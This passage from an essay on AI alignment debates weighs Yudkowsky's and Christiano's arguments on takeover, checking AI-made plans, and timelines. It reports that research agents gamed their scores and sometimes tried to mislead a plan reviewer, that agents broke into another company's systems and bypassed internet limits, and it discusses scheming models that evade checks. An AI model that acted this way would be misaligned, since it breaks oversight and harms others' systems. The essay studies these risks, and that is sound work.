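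An equal speed-up also leaves less time for anything AI can't accelerate. If the system were originally six years away, a law that takes three years to pass would come into force three years before the system arrived. If research went twice as fast, the law would come into force only as the system arrived.

AI can help alignment research even if the economy doesn't speed up first. AI research only has to accelerate before a takeover is possible, which is the most likely of the orders estimated above. The amount of help depends on the length of the gap. At double pace, alignment researchers would do six years' work in a three-year gap but only one year's work in a six-month gap.

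### Too weak to help, or too strong to check

In points 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that any AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to prevent catastrophe. He thinks aligning a weak system achieves little because another developer will later build a stronger one. Somebody therefore has to use AI for a "pivotal" task, one large enough to stop everybody else from building AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, but he thinks it shows roughly how much power the task would need. He argues that an AI that powerful would be deadly if its developers had failed to align it.

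Yudkowsky also thinks people couldn't check such an AI's plan before carrying it out (points 28 to 30). The AI would consider options its operators would never think of, and it would act in a world they only partly understand. They could foresee every effect of its plan only if the AI were much weaker than humans in that field. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and still can't tell why the air comes out cold.

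Christiano argues that safety does not depend on one decisive act, because aligned AI could reduce the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up opportunities that an unaligned AI could have exploited to grow explosively (disagreement 5). He also thinks people can check much of this work, because checking work is usually far easier than producing it (disagreement 19).

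Yudkowsky's argument is strong for a plan that people can carry out only once, but weaker for research. If an AI proposes a new training method, people can try it on a small model and discard it if it fails, without having to foresee all its effects. At some point, though, they have to rely on the method in a system that could kill them if it doesn't work, and tests on weaker models can't fully show whether it will. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He disputes only the claim that people can't learn from experiments and failures before then (disagreement 1).

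He also recognises that checking has limits. In a footnote to his list, he says that people who score an AI's work will make mistakes, which the AI will eventually learn to reproduce, and that people may not be able to recognise the consequences of some bad actions for many years.

### An experiment with AI alignment researchers

By August 2026, AI agents could do one kind of alignment research fairly well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks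 before trying again. Agents weren't allowed to use test data or copy a stronger model's answers, and a method didn't count if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and his co-authors also asked 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to devise methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents needed a little over six hours on average to do so. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

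Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents could revise theirs. The AI result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, the highest score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The scoring also made first attempts likely to fail, since a method got zero overall if it left even one benchmark unimproved. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or damaged the model's general abilities. The strongest researchers at AI companies might have done better than these 28.

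They conclude that people and AI could divide the work. Humans would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods at a scale humans can't match, and humans would refine what the agents found.

A second experiment came closer to what Christiano has in mind, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are only two points apart on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a model could align a far more capable successor.

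The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods reported as best came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on a high score might tamper with the scoring.

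These results give disagreement 7 some support, since AI that presumably can't take over is already doing useful alignment work. They don't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about failures that appear only in much more capable systems, because there is no benchmark for failures that haven't been seen yet. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may show up only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make experiments slow. They fear that alignment could then improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get. In the six-and-ten-year example, the method would then arrive later relative to the system.

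### Mistakes that reviewers miss

Christiano bases his view of checking on ordinary research and development, where a bad design usually fails when somebody tries it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that this experience carries over to alignment. They argue that AI could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if it did not want to deceive anyone.

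Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria, but others depend on judgements that people get systematically wrong. For example, when a model passes every honesty test, somebody still has to judge whether it will stay honest in situations too dangerous to test. If developers train AIs to do research by rewarding human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Some may also be unlike any mistake a human would make. An AI setting up a test for scheming might give a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

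Sound studies can also mislead when people combine them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly working against its developers, and that each study would miss this half the time. If ten independent studies find nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If the studies all depend on one shared assumption, so that they all succeed or fail together, it falls only to 11%. AI researchers with the same training are likely to share more assumptions than human researchers do, and may produce far more studies than anyone can check for hidden shared assumptions.

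Christiano suggests that developers could, for example, search for an AI that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals (disagreement 24). Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help by breaking a hard question into easier ones, but some of those will still need judgement, and existing methods don't combine connected evidence well. Their argument shows that the large volume of AI-written research in Christiano's scenario is worth much less if people can't check the final safety judgement, though it doesn't establish how often serious errors would get past reviewers.

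### Whether alarm leads to action

Christiano expected in a 2018 essay that "crazy stuff" would be happening before extremely powerful AI arrived, and that everyone would probably be "freaking out". Yudkowsky replied that people had freaked out about Covid-19 too, but the US drug regulator had kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries hadn't hurried to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. He thought politicians weren't even discussing measures that people who took the problem seriously would have adopted at once.

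By 2022 Christiano largely agreed. In 2019 he had put the chance of humanity rising to such a challenge at about even, but the pandemic lowered his confidence (agreement 13). He also doubted that there would be any clear alarm, and thought the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way even if everyone agreed about the risk (agreement 3).

The events of 2026 are a partial test. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, another of its agents bypassed limits on internet access, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after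 agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit explained in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

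The companies reacted faster than the comparison with Covid would suggest, and a pause in training is a real sacrifice. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it resumed work on its largest planned training run on 28 August. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that if one developer saw the danger and backed off, somebody else would go ahead. Neither a pause by a single company nor an accord without penalties does anything to prevent that. An effective response would have to bind developers who disagree with it, and last until somebody had a fix that others could trust.

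World growth was still near its trend when AI agents did things that alarmed people, so a useful warning doesn't require an economic transformation. A transformation might not provide a warning either, because many people would want more AI if it mainly brought cheaper goods and better medicines. Christiano himself expects that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment (agreement 9), so commercial success would not show that the systems were safe.

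### What shorter timelines take away

In the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, one reader, apparently Kokotajlo, said his views were roughly what Christiano's would be if Christiano expected powerful AI much sooner. Christiano asked whether shorter timelines should change any of his disagreements with Eliezer. At the time, Christiano put the chance of a "singularity" (runaway technological progress) at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

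Kokotajlo, if it was him, thought most of the disagreements would survive. But if Christiano raised the 2030 figure to 50%, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and less progress in understanding how models work inside, and his probability of catastrophe should rise significantly.

The commenter then described what he took to be Christiano's typical future. In 2035, humans still control large numbers of cheap, clever AI systems that lack a few key skills, such as pursuing goals over long periods. Small disasters have served as warnings, and there are probably treaties. Alignment researchers have had 13 more years to work, and ten times as many excellent ones have at least five years' experience. The singularity is at least five years away. He thought this future had a better than even chance of turning out well, but he didn't expect it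 to happen.

That future is hopeful mostly because it leaves many years between the transformation and the first system that could take over. If AI doubled the pace of research in 2027 and a system capable of takeover followed in 2029, the transformation would still come first, but there would be little time to negotiate treaties or train a new generation of researchers.

Some people doubt that more time beforehand is safer. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for an early start followed by gradual progress, which its writers found stronger than they had expected. One reason is that chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful, so a later breakthrough could spread across far more of them at once. Starting early would then lengthen the dangerous period, giving people more time to study the most relevant systems.

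AI could also make up for some of the missing years. If it made alignment research ten times as fast, researchers could do ten years' work in one, at least on problems whose answers people could check. It would be much harder to shorten the time governments need to negotiate a treaty and learn whether the other side is keeping to it.
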